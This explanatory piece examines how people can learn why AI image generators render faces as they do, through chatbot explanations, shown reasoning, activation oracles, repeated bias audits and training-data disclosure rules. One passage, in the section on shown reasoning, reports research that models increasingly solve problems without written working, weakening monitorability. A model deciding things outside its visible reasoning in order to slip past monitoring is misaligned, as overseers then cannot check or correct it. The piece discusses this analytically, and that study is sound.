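The clinic manager can't suppress a feature inside the image model, but if her headshot app has a chat window, she can ask why her skin came out lighter. She will probably get a fluent reply within seconds. Its reliability depends on which model wrote it and what information that model had.

| Source of the words | When a model writes them | What the model can use |
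|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's later account | After the picture is finished | The conversation, usually the finished picture, sometimes the rewritten prompt |
| Shown reasoning | Before drawing starts | The user's request, hidden instructions and anything the model has looked up |
| An activation oracle | Once the run has reached a chosen step | The image model's activations at that step, and the question |

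### A chatbot's later account

Suppose the system replies, "I brightened your skin to match studio lighting." In a product where a chat model writes the prompt and a separate image model draws the picture, the chat model never receives the image model's activations. It can compare the selfie with the headshot, as the manager can, and produce a likely reason for the difference. It could easily write the same sentence if the real cause were skewed training data or the random seed.

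Part of such an account can still be reliable. If the prompt the chat model wrote is still in the conversation, the model can quote it. The manager could then see whether the prompt included "flawless skin", but not why the model included or omitted it.

Combining the two models in one network wouldn't solve the problem. To train a network to explain its pictures truthfully, a company would need many true explanations, and it doesn't have them for most details the prompt leaves open.

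Chatbots can make mistakes even on the easier task of describing a picture. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026) found cases in which a multimodal model attended to the right part of an image but described it with the wrong attribute. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of chatbots explaining their own pictures, though one would be simple to run on an open-weight model. If the chatbot attributes a doctor's grey hair to the word "experienced" in the prompt, a researcher can delete the word, generate the picture again with the same seed, and see whether the hair changes.

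### Reasoning shown before the picture

Some generators write out their reasoning before they draw, much as ChatGPT does in thinking mode. This reasoning is more promising as an explanation than one given afterward, because it can influence the picture.

*On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) sets two conditions for faithful reasoning in models that answer questions about images. The reasoning must causally affect the answer, and it must contain enough information to reach the answer by itself. Both conditions also make sense for models that generate images.

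Developers often argue for written reasoning by comparing pictures made with and without it. *Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni* (2025), for example, reports that without reasoning the model made mistakes such as drawing apple trees bearing fruit in winter. But turning the reasoning on adds length, facts and description at once, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026) replaced the model's reasoning with other text and kept the seed and settings the same. Their main test used BAGEL, an open-weight model that reasons and draws in one network, with prompts that describe something without naming it. An AI judge scored each picture from 0 to 2 on whether it showed the thing described.

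The average score was 0.87 without reasoning. BAGEL's own reasoning, about 131 words long, raised it to 1.27, while a similar amount of empty advice about photography resulted in 0.82, so the content mattered. But a sentence of about 30 words from an unrelated language model raised the score almost as much, to 1.24, mainly by identifying the subject.

The reasoning therefore works much like a rewritten prompt and is useful to users in the same way. In one case, BAGEL's reasoning changed "a bird embodying French heritage" to a spaniel in a palace, and a user who got the spaniel could find the mistake by reading the reasoning.

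The researchers also tested which details carry over from the reasoning to the picture. They wrote 20 scenes in which only the reasoning specified certain details, such as a green watering can and exactly two potted plants on a windowsill. They then removed or changed those details and regenerated the pictures. The table shows the effect on the share of matching pictures, in percentage points. T2I-R1 is a generator whose developers used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning.

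| Change to the text | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating a colour | +58 | +53 | +45 |
| Changing the colour | +67 | +75 | +53 |
| Stating a number | +17 | +15 | +10 |
| Changing the number from two to five | +10 | +12 | −2 |

If the reasoning mentions a green watering can and the picture shows one, the text is probably part of the cause, but a match on the number of plants, such as two in both, may well be a coincidence. Each figure comes from only 60 pictures per version of the text, and the researchers didn't test the effect on a person's sex or skin tone.

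The exact wording also mattered. When the researchers paraphrased T2I-R1's text without changing its meaning, the share of pictures with the right colour fell by 37 percentage points. A user would read the two versions as the same explanation, even though they affected the picture quite differently.

When one model writes and another draws, some of the text may never reach the second model. In another test, a language model wrote plans for Stable Diffusion XL, whose text encoder processes only 77 tokens, and about 93% of the plans were longer than that. When Xu, Zeng and Zhao cut the plans to fit, 272 of 286 pictures stayed identical to the last byte. A user could have read a sensible reason for the doctor's grey hair near the end of such a plan, even though those words had no effect on the picture. This limit is specific to older encoders, and BAGEL did no worse when the researchers moved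 the colour to the end of the text.

Even correct reasoning that reaches the drawing stage may not match the picture. In *UReason*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models prompts that required the models to work out what to draw, such as how many objects remain after a series of events. According to an AI judge, BAGEL's reasoning was right 93.4% of the time, but only 17.8% of its pictures were. So for at least three-quarters of the prompts, a user would have read a correct description of what to draw but received a wrong picture.

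BAGEL's reasoning ended with a refined prompt. When the researchers passed on only that prompt, without the original request or the intermediate thoughts, 62.6% of the pictures were right. The refined prompt therefore often contained enough information, but the text around it interfered. Repeating the refined prompt eight times lowered BAGEL's score by only six points, so length alone doesn't explain the interference.

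Yang and colleagues suspect that the intermediate thoughts interfere with the picture. While drawing, BAGEL gave those thoughts more than half as much attention as it gave the refined prompt. If the thoughts mentioned a woman doctor but the refined prompt specified a man, both might affect the picture.

The researchers didn't test closed products. They left out Google's Nano Banana Pro, for example, because they couldn't tell whether a single network does both the reasoning and the drawing.

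Users might also draw conclusions from what the reasoning leaves out, such as assuming that the model didn't plan to change skin tone because the reasoning never mentions it. Research on language models suggests that this is risky. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

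One such property is that models need to write down their steps to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The best model tested before it could solve problems that would take about 6 minutes.

These tests didn't involve pictures. But in many products a language model plans the picture, and that model may be able to decide a detail without writing anything about it. If a user's battle scene comes out with no blood, the user can't rule out a hidden safety rule just because none appears in the model's written reasoning.

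### A second model that reads the activations

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, which it takes as input, so it doesn't rely on that model's own words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues developed general-purpose versions for language models in *Activation Oracles* (2025). In one test, the model being examined had learned to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model.

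In November 2026, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu extended the method to image generators with their Diffusion-specific Activation Oracle, described in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*. They ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 steps per picture and saved activations at steps 6, 13 and 21. Each saved set had 1,536 numbers for each of 1,024 positions in the picture. A small network condensed the set into 64 items. The 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1 received these items in place of words, followed by the question.

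The training data came from 500,000 pictures and included about 2.5 million pairs of questions and answers. Most pictures had two questions about details the prompt specified and three about details it left open. For the prompt "capital letter a", one question was about the letter's colour, and the answer was dark green. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, wrote the pairs, and the researchers filtered out many questions that it could answer without the prompt or the picture. They trained a separate oracle for each of the three steps, and each oracle took about nine days to train on one processor.

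They compared the oracle with a somewhat larger model that can interpret images, which answered the same questions from the half-finished picture, the generator's current estimate of the clean image. The table gives the share of answers at step 6 that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash marked correct.

| What the answer was based on | Details in the prompt | Open details |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle with the question alone | 12.2% | 35.9% |
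| Oracle with another picture's activations | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Larger model with the half-finished picture | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

The activations evidently contain information about the final picture that isn't yet visible in the half-finished one. But the oracle got more than a third of the open details right without any activations, so some of its correct answers are probably lucky guesses. Even with the right activations, about a third of its answers on open details were wrong, and wrong answers can be just as fluent.

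An oracle can also get answers right by taking a shortcut. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle for language models may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. An oracle for pictures could similarly recover the prompt and guess the rest. To check for this, Yamamoto and colleagues gave a language model the full prompt, and gave the larger model both the prompt and the half-finished picture. The oracle beat both models on open details at every step they tested.

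The oracle could read some open details much earlier than others. After step 6, its answers improved relatively little on layout, lighting, camera angle and whether an object was present, but much more on texture, clothing, hair, colour and the exact type of object. Colour and material became clearer mostly between steps 6 and 13, and the number of objects mostly between steps 13 and 21.

A detail can be readable before it is fixed. In the experiments by Görgün and colleagues in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models*, switching prompts around the middle of a run could still change a person's gender, so an early reading of "a man" might only describe where the picture was heading. A failed reading is harder to interpret, because the information may not be there yet, or the oracle may be unable to extract it.

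Yamamoto and colleagues also describe a parallel study in which Dahary and colleagues read the activations for the prompt's tokens instead of the picture's. Those activations contained substantial information about the final picture even early in the run. This is consistent with the feedback loop that Chen and colleagues suspected in Stable Diffusion 3, where the emerging picture of a man changes how the model represents the text.

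### Using the oracle to change pictures

An oracle might give correct answers by picking up patterns in the activations that have no effect on the picture. To test this, the researchers used its answers to steer the image model. To get a pencil-sketch look, they trained a low-rank correction to the image model's weights so that the oracle would favour the answer "Pencil" over "Photography" at step 6. For each question, training reduced this quantity:

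$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(\ell^{+} - \ell^{-})}\right)$$

- $\ell^{+}$ is the average log-probability per token that the oracle gives to the wanted answer.
- $\ell^{-}$ is the same for the unwanted answer.

The result is about 0.69 when the two answers are equally likely and 0.05 when the wanted answer scores 3 higher than the other. If the oracle had relied on irrelevant patterns, training could have lowered this number without making the pictures look more like pencil sketches.

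The pictures did change as intended. The researchers tried eight effects, including watercolour, rain and golden-hour light, and compared methods under the same limits on overall change to the picture. At the tightest limit, the oracle's success rate was 0.406, compared with 0.168 for Concept Sliders, an existing method that trains a correction from contrasting phrases, and 0.164 when the larger model and the half-finished picture replaced the oracle.

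At the loosest limit, the oracle led Concept Sliders by only 0.812 to 0.758, so its main advantage is in making small changes. The researchers chose each method's best strength using the same 32 prompts per effect that they used for scoring, so all these rates are probably somewhat inflated.

They also used the oracle to find parts of the image model that affect a particular detail. They generated pairs of pictures from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red or a blue door. They then scored 1,375 components, mostly individual attention heads:

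$$\text{score}_c = (w_{c,\text{red}} - w_{c,\text{blue}}) \cdot g_c$$

- $w_{c,\text{red}}$ and $w_{c,\text{blue}}$ are the outputs of component $c$ in the two runs.
- $g_c$ measures how quickly the oracle's preference for "red" over "blue" would rise if each number in that output rose slightly. The researchers averaged it over 32 blends of the two runs.

A component gets a high score if its output differs between the runs in a way that affects the oracle's answer. To test whether these components also affect the picture, the researchers copied the outputs of the four highest-scoring ones from one run into the other. The picture took on the attribute of the run they had copied from in 56.2% of cases, compared with 7.5% for four random components. With 32 components, the rates were 86.3% and 12.5%.

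Some components scored highly for every attribute, especially one in the model's first block of layers. These may matter for drawing in general rather than for the colour of doors. So the researchers steered only the top eight components for an attribute, which worked 34.4% of the time, compared with 16.9% for the top eight for an unrelated attribute and 8.1% for eight random ones. The oracle can find parts of the model that are especially relevant to one detail, although steering the unrelated ones also had some effect.

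### What the picture will show, and why

These results come from one image model and one reading model, with a single training run for each step. AI models marked all the answers, and the researchers didn't check the marks against human judgements. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed on more than 90% of the oracle's answers, so a quirk of one judge probably doesn't explain the results, but both judges could make the same mistakes.

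The training questions limit the oracle further, because they were all about the prompt or the finished picture. Given the activations for the corridor doctor at step 6, when the picture is still a blur, the oracle might correctly predict that the doctor will be a man. But it wasn't trained to explain why, so its answer to that question could be as much of a guess as the chatbot's.

A forecast can still help an engineer look for a cause. Suppose the oracle's answer for the manager's headshot is "light skin" at step 6, but changes to "brown skin" when the engineer removes "bright studio light" from the prompt and keeps the same seed. If the finished pictures differ in the same way, those words helped to lighten her skin, and the oracle could detect their effect by step 6. The component scores could then suggest which parts of the model were involved. None of this would reveal which photographs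 led the model to associate studio light with lighter skin, or whether anyone at the company had noticed.

A provider could build an oracle into its app, though it would probably have to train a new one whenever it changed the image model. The manager could then ask whether the lighter skin was already readable early in the run. The oracle would answer from the activations that produced her headshot, but if it were no more accurate than this one, it would be wrong about a third of the time.

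## What repeated testing from outside can show

The clinic manager can learn something about her app by entering the same prompt many times, counting what appears in the pictures, then changing one word and counting again. Researchers call a systematic version of this an audit. It works on closed models because it needs only prompts and pictures, not access to the model's activations.

### Why one picture proves little

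Suppose a user enters "a doctor talking to a patient" once and the generator draws a male doctor. That is weak evidence that it draws only male doctors, because a generator that draws men and women equally often would give the same result half the time. Twenty male doctors in a row would be much stronger evidence, because that generator would produce such a run only about once in a million sets of twenty.

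Even then, she couldn't conclude that the app never draws women doctors. If it draws them at a rate $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ separate pictures is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually rule out a rate only if it would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is therefore

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation on the right is the rule of three. For 20 pictures it gives 15%, and the exact formula gives about 14%, so the app might still draw a woman in up to one picture out of seven. To lower the limit to 1%, the manager would need about 300 pictures with no women.

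### Changing one word

To learn how a word affects the pictures, a tester compares two sets whose prompts differ only in that word. Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, asked three systems for a "color portrait photograph" of a person, a warm person or a competent person. They made 64 pictures per prompt on each system, half in early March 2025 and half four weeks later, and labelled them by hand. The table gives the share that showed women.

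| Prompt | Stable Diffusion XL | DALL·E 3 | Midjourney 6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 87.5% | 48.4% | 84.4% |
| Warm person | 81.3% | 45.3% | 87.5% |
| Competent person | 0% | 28.1% | 42.2% |

The researchers had predicted that "person" would produce mostly men, but it didn't. They had also predicted that "warm" would add women, but it made hardly any difference. The result for "warm" makes the result for "competent" more convincing, because it shows that adding an adjective doesn't by itself change the balance of men and women.

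Small gaps between two sets can easily be chance. A rough margin for the difference is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two shares and $n$ is the number of pictures in each set. When both shares are near one half, the margin is about 31 percentage points with 20 pictures per set and 14 with 100. Midjourney's rise from 84.4% to 87.5% is well within its margin of 12 points. Stable Diffusion's fall from 87.5% to zero is far outside any margin.

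If a shift is large enough, people can even infer something about a single picture from it. If the true rates match the Stable Diffusion samples and someone ran both prompts from the same seeds, adding "competent" would change a woman to a man in 87.5% of the runs. A man in a "competent person" picture would therefore probably have been a woman without that word. On DALL·E 3, the share of men rose only from 51.6% to 71.9%. By the same reasoning, the word accounts for at least 28% of the men in the "competent person" pictures (20.3 points divided by 71.9), but nobody can tell which ones.

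*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* shows how much a near-synonym can change the pictures. With 400 pictures per prompt, GPT Image 1.5 drew men 99.2% of the time for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone". *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) describes a smaller test with 67 occupations on Midjourney. Men appeared in 82.1% of the pictures when the prompt named the occupation, but in 65.7% when it described the work. Each occupation got only one picture per wording, so the results are useful for averages across occupations but provide very little evidence about any particular one.

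The language of the prompt can also affect the pictures. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) examined 21,140 pictures of people at work, made by five models that are now fairly old. On Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the researchers' software labelled 68% of faces white with English prompts and 97% with German ones. An audit in English may therefore be a poor guide for a clinic in Hamburg that writes its prompts in German.

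### What an average can hide

Providers can run these tests too, and in March 2025 OpenAI published some results for GPT-4o's image generator. The company used prompts that left a person's gender open, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person". It sampled each prompt 20 times and counted how many prompts produced more than one gender. It also reported Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly results are spread. For two outcomes with shares $p$ and $1-p$, entropy is

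$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when every picture shows the same gender and 1 when the split is even. The third column below is calculated from OpenAI's overall shares, and the last two columns are OpenAI's own figures.

| Pictures | Men / women overall | Entropy of that overall split | Entropy OpenAI reported | Prompts that gave both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, DALL·E 3 | 86% / 14% | 0.58 | 0.17 | 35% |
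| Individuals, GPT-4o | 79% / 21% | 0.74 | 0.27 | 46% |
| Groups, GPT-4o | 56% / 44% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 100% |

The 79/21 split for individuals has an entropy of 0.74, while OpenAI reported 0.27. These figures can both be right if the first describes all the pictures together and the second is an average over prompts. In an invented example, "doctor" gives 20 men and "nurse" gives 20 women. The 40 pictures together are perfectly balanced, with an entropy of 1, but each prompt has an entropy of 0, so the average is also 0. A user who types "doctor" gets a man every time, even though the full set is balanced.

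OpenAI apparently averaged in this second way. It wrote that it computes shares for pictures made from the same prompt, and that it uses entropy and the frequency of mixed results because these shares are hard to interpret across many prompts. It never states outright that 0.27 is an average of the entropies for each prompt, but the numbers fit that reading. If prompts are weighted equally, the average of their entropies can't exceed the entropy of the pooled pictures, and the reported figure doesn't exceed it in any of the three rows. Pooling the pictures couldn't give 0.27 for a 79/21 split.

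If that reading is correct, the 54% of prompts that gave only one gender had an entropy of 0, and the other 46% must have averaged about 0.59 (0.27 divided by 0.46). That is the entropy of roughly an 86/14 split, so when a prompt produced both men and women, a typical set of 20 had about 17 of one and 3 of the other. For groups, there was almost no such gap, and every prompt produced both.

The 46% also depends on the number of samples. If a prompt produces a picture of a woman 5% of the time, the chance of getting at least one woman is 64% in 20 pictures but only 23% in 5. Someone who asks for four pictures of a doctor will see mixed results much less often than OpenAI did.

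OpenAI separately tested prompts for which variety would be wrong, such as "The founding fathers". GPT-4o's pictures matched the expected attributes 97% of the time, compared with 92% for DALL·E 3.

The same problem with totals arises when an audit combines systems. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Google's model drew women 93.7% of the time and OpenAI's 29.4%. Combining all 3,200 pictures gives 61.5%, a mild tilt toward women that neither model showed.

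### Audits of newer systems

In the 2025 document, OpenAI called entropy and the frequency of mixed results "key metrics for measuring progress". The system cards it published for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and Images 2.5 that September include neither metric nor any other demographic evaluation. OpenAI may have run the tests and kept the results private. Readers can't use the cards to check whether the 79/21 split has improved, so they have to rely on outside audits.

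In *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education*, Entezami, Lan and Endres (2026) tested GPT Image 2 and Google's Imagen 4 with 25 prompts based on university lecture topics. They made 10 pictures per prompt with each model, and two people labelled all 500. Pictures of one person mostly showed light-skinned men, while pictures of groups were generally diverse. OpenAI had reported the same contrast for GPT-4o. A lecturer who judges a system by its pictures of teams may therefore greatly overestimate the diversity of its pictures of lone programmers.

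Newer releases in a model family aren't reliably more balanced. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) covers 20 occupations and four generations of Stable Diffusion, with 100 pictures for each combination. Men appeared in 76.4% of the 8,000 pictures, and in 57.6% of those for historically female occupations. Stable Diffusion XL was more skewed than both the older version 1.5 and the newer Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But when Weinmann and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion XL for "a person", it drew a woman in seven out of eight pictures. A single bias score would hide that the model leans toward women for people in general and toward men for people at work.

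Whether a result counts as biased also depends on the comparison. The pictures in *Newer Is Not Fairer* underrepresented women relative to the US workforce. Klassert and colleagues found that four of their five models drew fewer men in technical jobs than German employment statistics would suggest. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and job categories also differed, but readers can't interpret a claim that a generator "exaggerates" without knowing which figures its pictures were compared with.

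Audits can cover subtler details than gender. The largest recent one, *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026), analysed 51,300 faces from 27 generators, made with prompts that didn't mention looks. The researchers also had 550 people rate the looks of some of these faces, along with photographs of real people, on a scale from 1 to 7. The photographs averaged 3.10, and all 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored 0.34 to 2.06 points higher. The clinic manager's younger-looking headshot would fit this pattern, although the study tested faces made from text, not edited selfies.

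The study's automated measures and human ratings moved in opposite directions across versions of Midjourney. The advantage of Midjourney's faces over photographs shrank from 0.88 standard deviations in version 6 to 0.77 in version 7 and 0.36 in version 8 when scored by software, but grew from 0.97 points to 1.57 and then 1.62 when rated by people. Someone who read only one set of scores could draw the wrong conclusion about whether the problem was going away. The researchers rely on the human ratings for claims about how attractive people find the faces, which seems right.

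People are less dependable when they have to notice a skew without counting. Messingschlager and Appel (2026), in *Algorithmic bias in image-generating artificial intelligence*, first found that generated portraits of people in science, technology, engineering and mathematics almost exclusively showed white men, who also tended to be older. (Weinmann and colleagues, two of whom worked on both studies, describe the portraits as Midjourney pictures of scientists from 2023, so they say little about today's models.)

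An experiment with 495 people then tested viewers' responses. Participants saw pictures of college students as less biased if told that AI had made them. For pictures of older people, the AI label didn't have that effect, and participants reported more moral outrage if they believed that AI rather than a person had made the pictures. Reactions to an AI label evidently depend on who is in the picture, and they can't replace counting what the pictures show.

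*GLEaN* (2026) presents a method for making the counts easier to grasp. The method generates many portraits, lines up the faces and takes the median value of each pixel, producing a single blended face that people can understand without statistics. The blend shows the typical result well but not the spread, since it will probably look like a man whether men make up 79% of the portraits or 99%.

### What the counts can't settle

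A one-word test can show that a word changed the pictures, but not where in the system the change happened. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, had ChatGPT write short stories about judges, pastors, rappers and poets, without names or demographic details, and then illustrate them with DALL·E 3. All 20 judges and all 20 pastors were white men. Women appeared in the background of 12 of the pictures of judges and 17 of those of pastors.

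Ferreira suggested that the long prompts had bypassed OpenAI's measures for varying who appears. But the chat model had rewritten each story before the image model received it, so either the rewriting or the image model could have caused the uniformity. It is also unclear which measures were still in place, because the hidden instruction about ancestry that Leben extracted had disappeared by January 2024. Ferreira also submitted the stories ten at a time, and one picture in a conversation may influence the next, so twenty pictures of judges made this way are weaker evidence than twenty from separate chats.

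The same uncertainty applies to the surprising results that show a surplus of women. Both Weinmann and colleagues and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* suggest that the surplus may come from an attempt to correct an older bias towards men. That is plausible, and Kim and colleagues suspected something similar in FLUX.2, but no number of pictures could confirm it.

A provider can also change a closed system without telling anyone. Weinmann and colleagues sampled twice to guard against a short-lived fluctuation, but they used only 32 pictures per prompt each time. When a trait appears in about half the pictures, two batches of that size would have to differ by about 25 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A tester who found such a difference still wouldn't know whether the provider had replaced the model, edited an instruction or adjusted a filter. Alvero and colleagues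 faced the same difficulty with announced releases, which change the training data, tuning, filtering and design all at once. A product name can also cover more than one model, as Images 2.5 covers Sunburst and Flare.

Auditors also have to choose what to count. A generated doctor has no race or gender to look up, so every label records how the figure appears to a person or a program. Many audits, including the one by Weinmann and colleagues, allow only "man" or "woman". Entezami and colleagues added a category for androgynous figures and one for uncertain skin tones.

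Labelling programs do well on easy cases. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a test on 1,832 generated faces whose intended attributes were known. FairFace labelled gender correctly 99.7% of the time and race 95.7%. DeepFace, which produced the gender and race figures in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, was right 92.7% of the time on gender and 87.7% on race.

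Errors of that size are too small to explain a result like the drop from 99.2% men to 27.5%, but they matter for rare cases. If DeepFace misread 7% of women as men, a set containing only women would appear to be 7% men, close to the 6.3% measured for Google's model. DeepFace was probably more accurate than that on Google's pictures, since it labelled only 0.5% of those for the prompt "someone" as men. Still, an auditor who wants to know whether a group appears rarely or never should look at the pictures.

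The check also left out Middle Eastern and Latino faces, because programs often confuse them with others. This probably inflates the scores for race. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) compares three labelling methods. All three agreed on 53% to 80% of the faces that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino. For those two groups, an audit's percentages may depend more on the labelling program than on the generator.

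Measuring skin colour directly avoids racial categories but introduces other errors. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* found that the generated women's skin measured darker than the men's, even after correction for the colour of the light. This seems to be partly because the models had given the women blush and warm-toned makeup.

### How users explain their results

Some users' theories about how image generators work interfere with testing them. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied 17 artists and hobbyists, ten of whom agreed beforehand that they understood the inner workings of image generators. Five of the 17 thought the tool searches for online images and combines them, and another five thought it retrieves pictures from a stored collection.

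The mix of men and women in a set of generated doctors depends partly on the guidance strength, the provider's tuning and any hidden rewriting of the prompt. A search would involve none of these, so someone who believes the generator searches the internet or a stored collection might mistake a run of male doctors for a fair sample of the pictures there.

Several participants also blamed themselves for bad results. "It's all about the prompt... not AI, just prompt," one said. Some of the ten-year-olds in Zanardi's study had blamed their wording too. The belief is partly right, since wording has large effects. But a user who rewrites the prompt after every disappointing picture never sees two results from the same prompt, so they can't separate the effect of the new words from that of a new seed.

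After a short visual tutorial, 16 of the 17 participants said they better understood how the system interprets a text prompt. Liu and colleagues treat such ratings as background to the interviews, not as proof that the tutorial worked. Four participants preferred to follow their instincts and didn't want to engage fully with the tutorial. One doubted that background knowledge would improve the pictures, which may be true for someone who only wants a nice picture.

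### A test the clinic manager could run

The manager wants to know whether her headshot app lightens her skin, and she can find out in an afternoon. Most importantly, she needs to keep everything the same except what she is testing. Mind the Product's *How ChatGPT learned to mask its image bias without fixing it* describes an April 2026 test that used a fresh account, no memory or custom instructions, a separate chat for each role and identical wording. The test produced only 22 pictures, and the writer presents it as an illustration, but the same precautions would suit a larger test.

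She might decide in advance to make 20 headshots from the same selfie with the same request. Suppose 17 come out lighter. She then makes 20 more, adding the words "keep my skin tone exactly as it is", and 6 come out lighter. That difference of 55 percentage points is well beyond what chance would explain in sets of this size. She now knows that the app usually lightens her skin in this selfie and that adding those words largely prevents it. She should ask a colleague to judge the pictures without knowing which request produced them, because her own expectations could affect the count.

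She would learn more by changing the photograph. If a selfie in daylight comes out unchanged, the app may have been correcting for her yellow kitchen light. If a pale colleague runs the same test and also comes out lighter, the app may brighten every face. Moazzam instead varied the app, testing 25 of them, and could show that the loss of the hijab was not one company's mistake. None of these tests would show whether the tendency came from the model or from a hidden instruction.

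She should keep the original selfie, the exact wording, the date, the settings, the model name if the app gives one, and every picture, including those that came out well. If she sends these records to the company with her complaint, its engineers can try to reproduce the problem, which is hard to do from one bad headshot. She can also repeat the test after an update, when the earlier version will probably no longer be available.

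## What providers disclose and what the law requires

The clinic manager's forty headshots show that her app usually lightens her skin. The company behind the app knows which model it uses and which words it adds to her request, so the quickest way to learn more would be for the company to tell her. Companies publish some facts about their systems voluntarily and others because the law requires it, but nearly all of these facts describe the whole system rather than how it renders her face.

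### What a system card answers

A system card mainly describes how a model behaved in its maker's own tests. OpenAI's recent cards for image generators report safety checks but no demographic results. They also describe, in general terms, where the training data came from.

The card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes the training data in four sentences. OpenAI names three sources: public information on the internet, information it gets through partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". It also says it filters the data for quality, to "reduce personal information" and to keep out harmful material.

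Nobody can use OpenAI's paragraph on training data to check a particular image, even if all of it is true. A photographer can learn that public web pages, which include almost everything she has published, were a source, but not whether the model trained on her portraits. Someone who uploaded a selfie to ChatGPT can learn that some users' information went into training, but not whether the selfie did. A researcher who suspects that the training portraits showed too few dark-skinned people finds no numbers. The paragraph covers both new models, Sunburst and Flare, and OpenAI introduces it with the words "like OpenAI's other models", so it can't explain any difference between them.

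A disclosure is useful if a specific picture could show it to be false. Examples include the statement "We trained on no photographs that users uploaded" and a list of the websites the company copied.

Published policies have a similar weakness. Muzychuk, Vysotska and colleagues, in *AI system behavior on images involving personal data and IP rights*, scored the rules of four image platforms on 21 criteria, such as whether a platform treats a face as biometric data. They then uploaded nine trademarks that depict people and asked each platform either to redraw the image slightly or to create a different one inspired by it. The rules alone would not have led a reader to expect the results. On two of the four platforms, including OpenAI's, the "different" images were on average closer to the original than the redrawn ones. The platforms with more detailed rules also tended to stay closer to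 the original, although four platforms are too few to establish a pattern.

### How much the makers of image models disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of public disclosure. (A foundation model is a large model on which other products are built.) The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the drop may be due to a harder test, since the team replaced many indicators and raised the standard for others.

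Midjourney, one of the best-known makers of image generators, scored 14 and tied with xAI for last place. The *Midjourney Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models gives the company zero on all 29 indicators for training data and computing power. The assessors found an old press release in which Google Cloud announced Midjourney as a customer, but they gave no point because they couldn't tell whether it applied to the current model.

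OpenAI, Google and xAI also make image generators, but their scores mostly concern other products. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the index assessed OpenAI on o3, Google on Gemini 2.5 and xAI on Grok 3. Only Midjourney was scored on a dedicated image generator, Midjourney V7. Still, the results for OpenAI and Google are consistent with their lack of disclosure about image models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Midjourney all scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size, components and architecture.

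In the index, four companies that sell mainly to businesses also earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models. Business customers can perhaps refuse to sign a contract until they get answers, leverage that someone paying for a set of headshots doesn't have.

Even a high score wouldn't guarantee that a company's disclosures cover a particular photograph. Several of the data indicators require only the company's five largest sources of a given type, so a photographer whose website isn't among them would learn nothing about her own work from those indicators. Another indicator requires a full list of the data that outsiders can obtain, which is what she would need.

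### Training-data summaries

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, from which users can learn what kinds of material a model was trained on. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a large text-to-image model normally counts as general-purpose. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendment to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change those dates.

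In the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and describe licensed, user-supplied and synthetic data. For material copied from the web, they must list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content taken. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

Suppose a provider copied pictures from 2 million domains and its list named 200,000 of them. A big photo-sharing site would surely be on the list. A photographer who posted there would know that the provider had used the site, but not whether it had used her pictures. If she had published only on her own small website, the list would probably omit it even if the provider had copied her pictures, so she could not learn from the list whether it had.

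California's training-data law, AB 2013, required developers to post a summary on their websites by January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and available to Californians. The summary must address twelve points, including:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- the number of data points, which may be a general range
- whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information
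- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- when the developer collected it, and whether it used synthetic data

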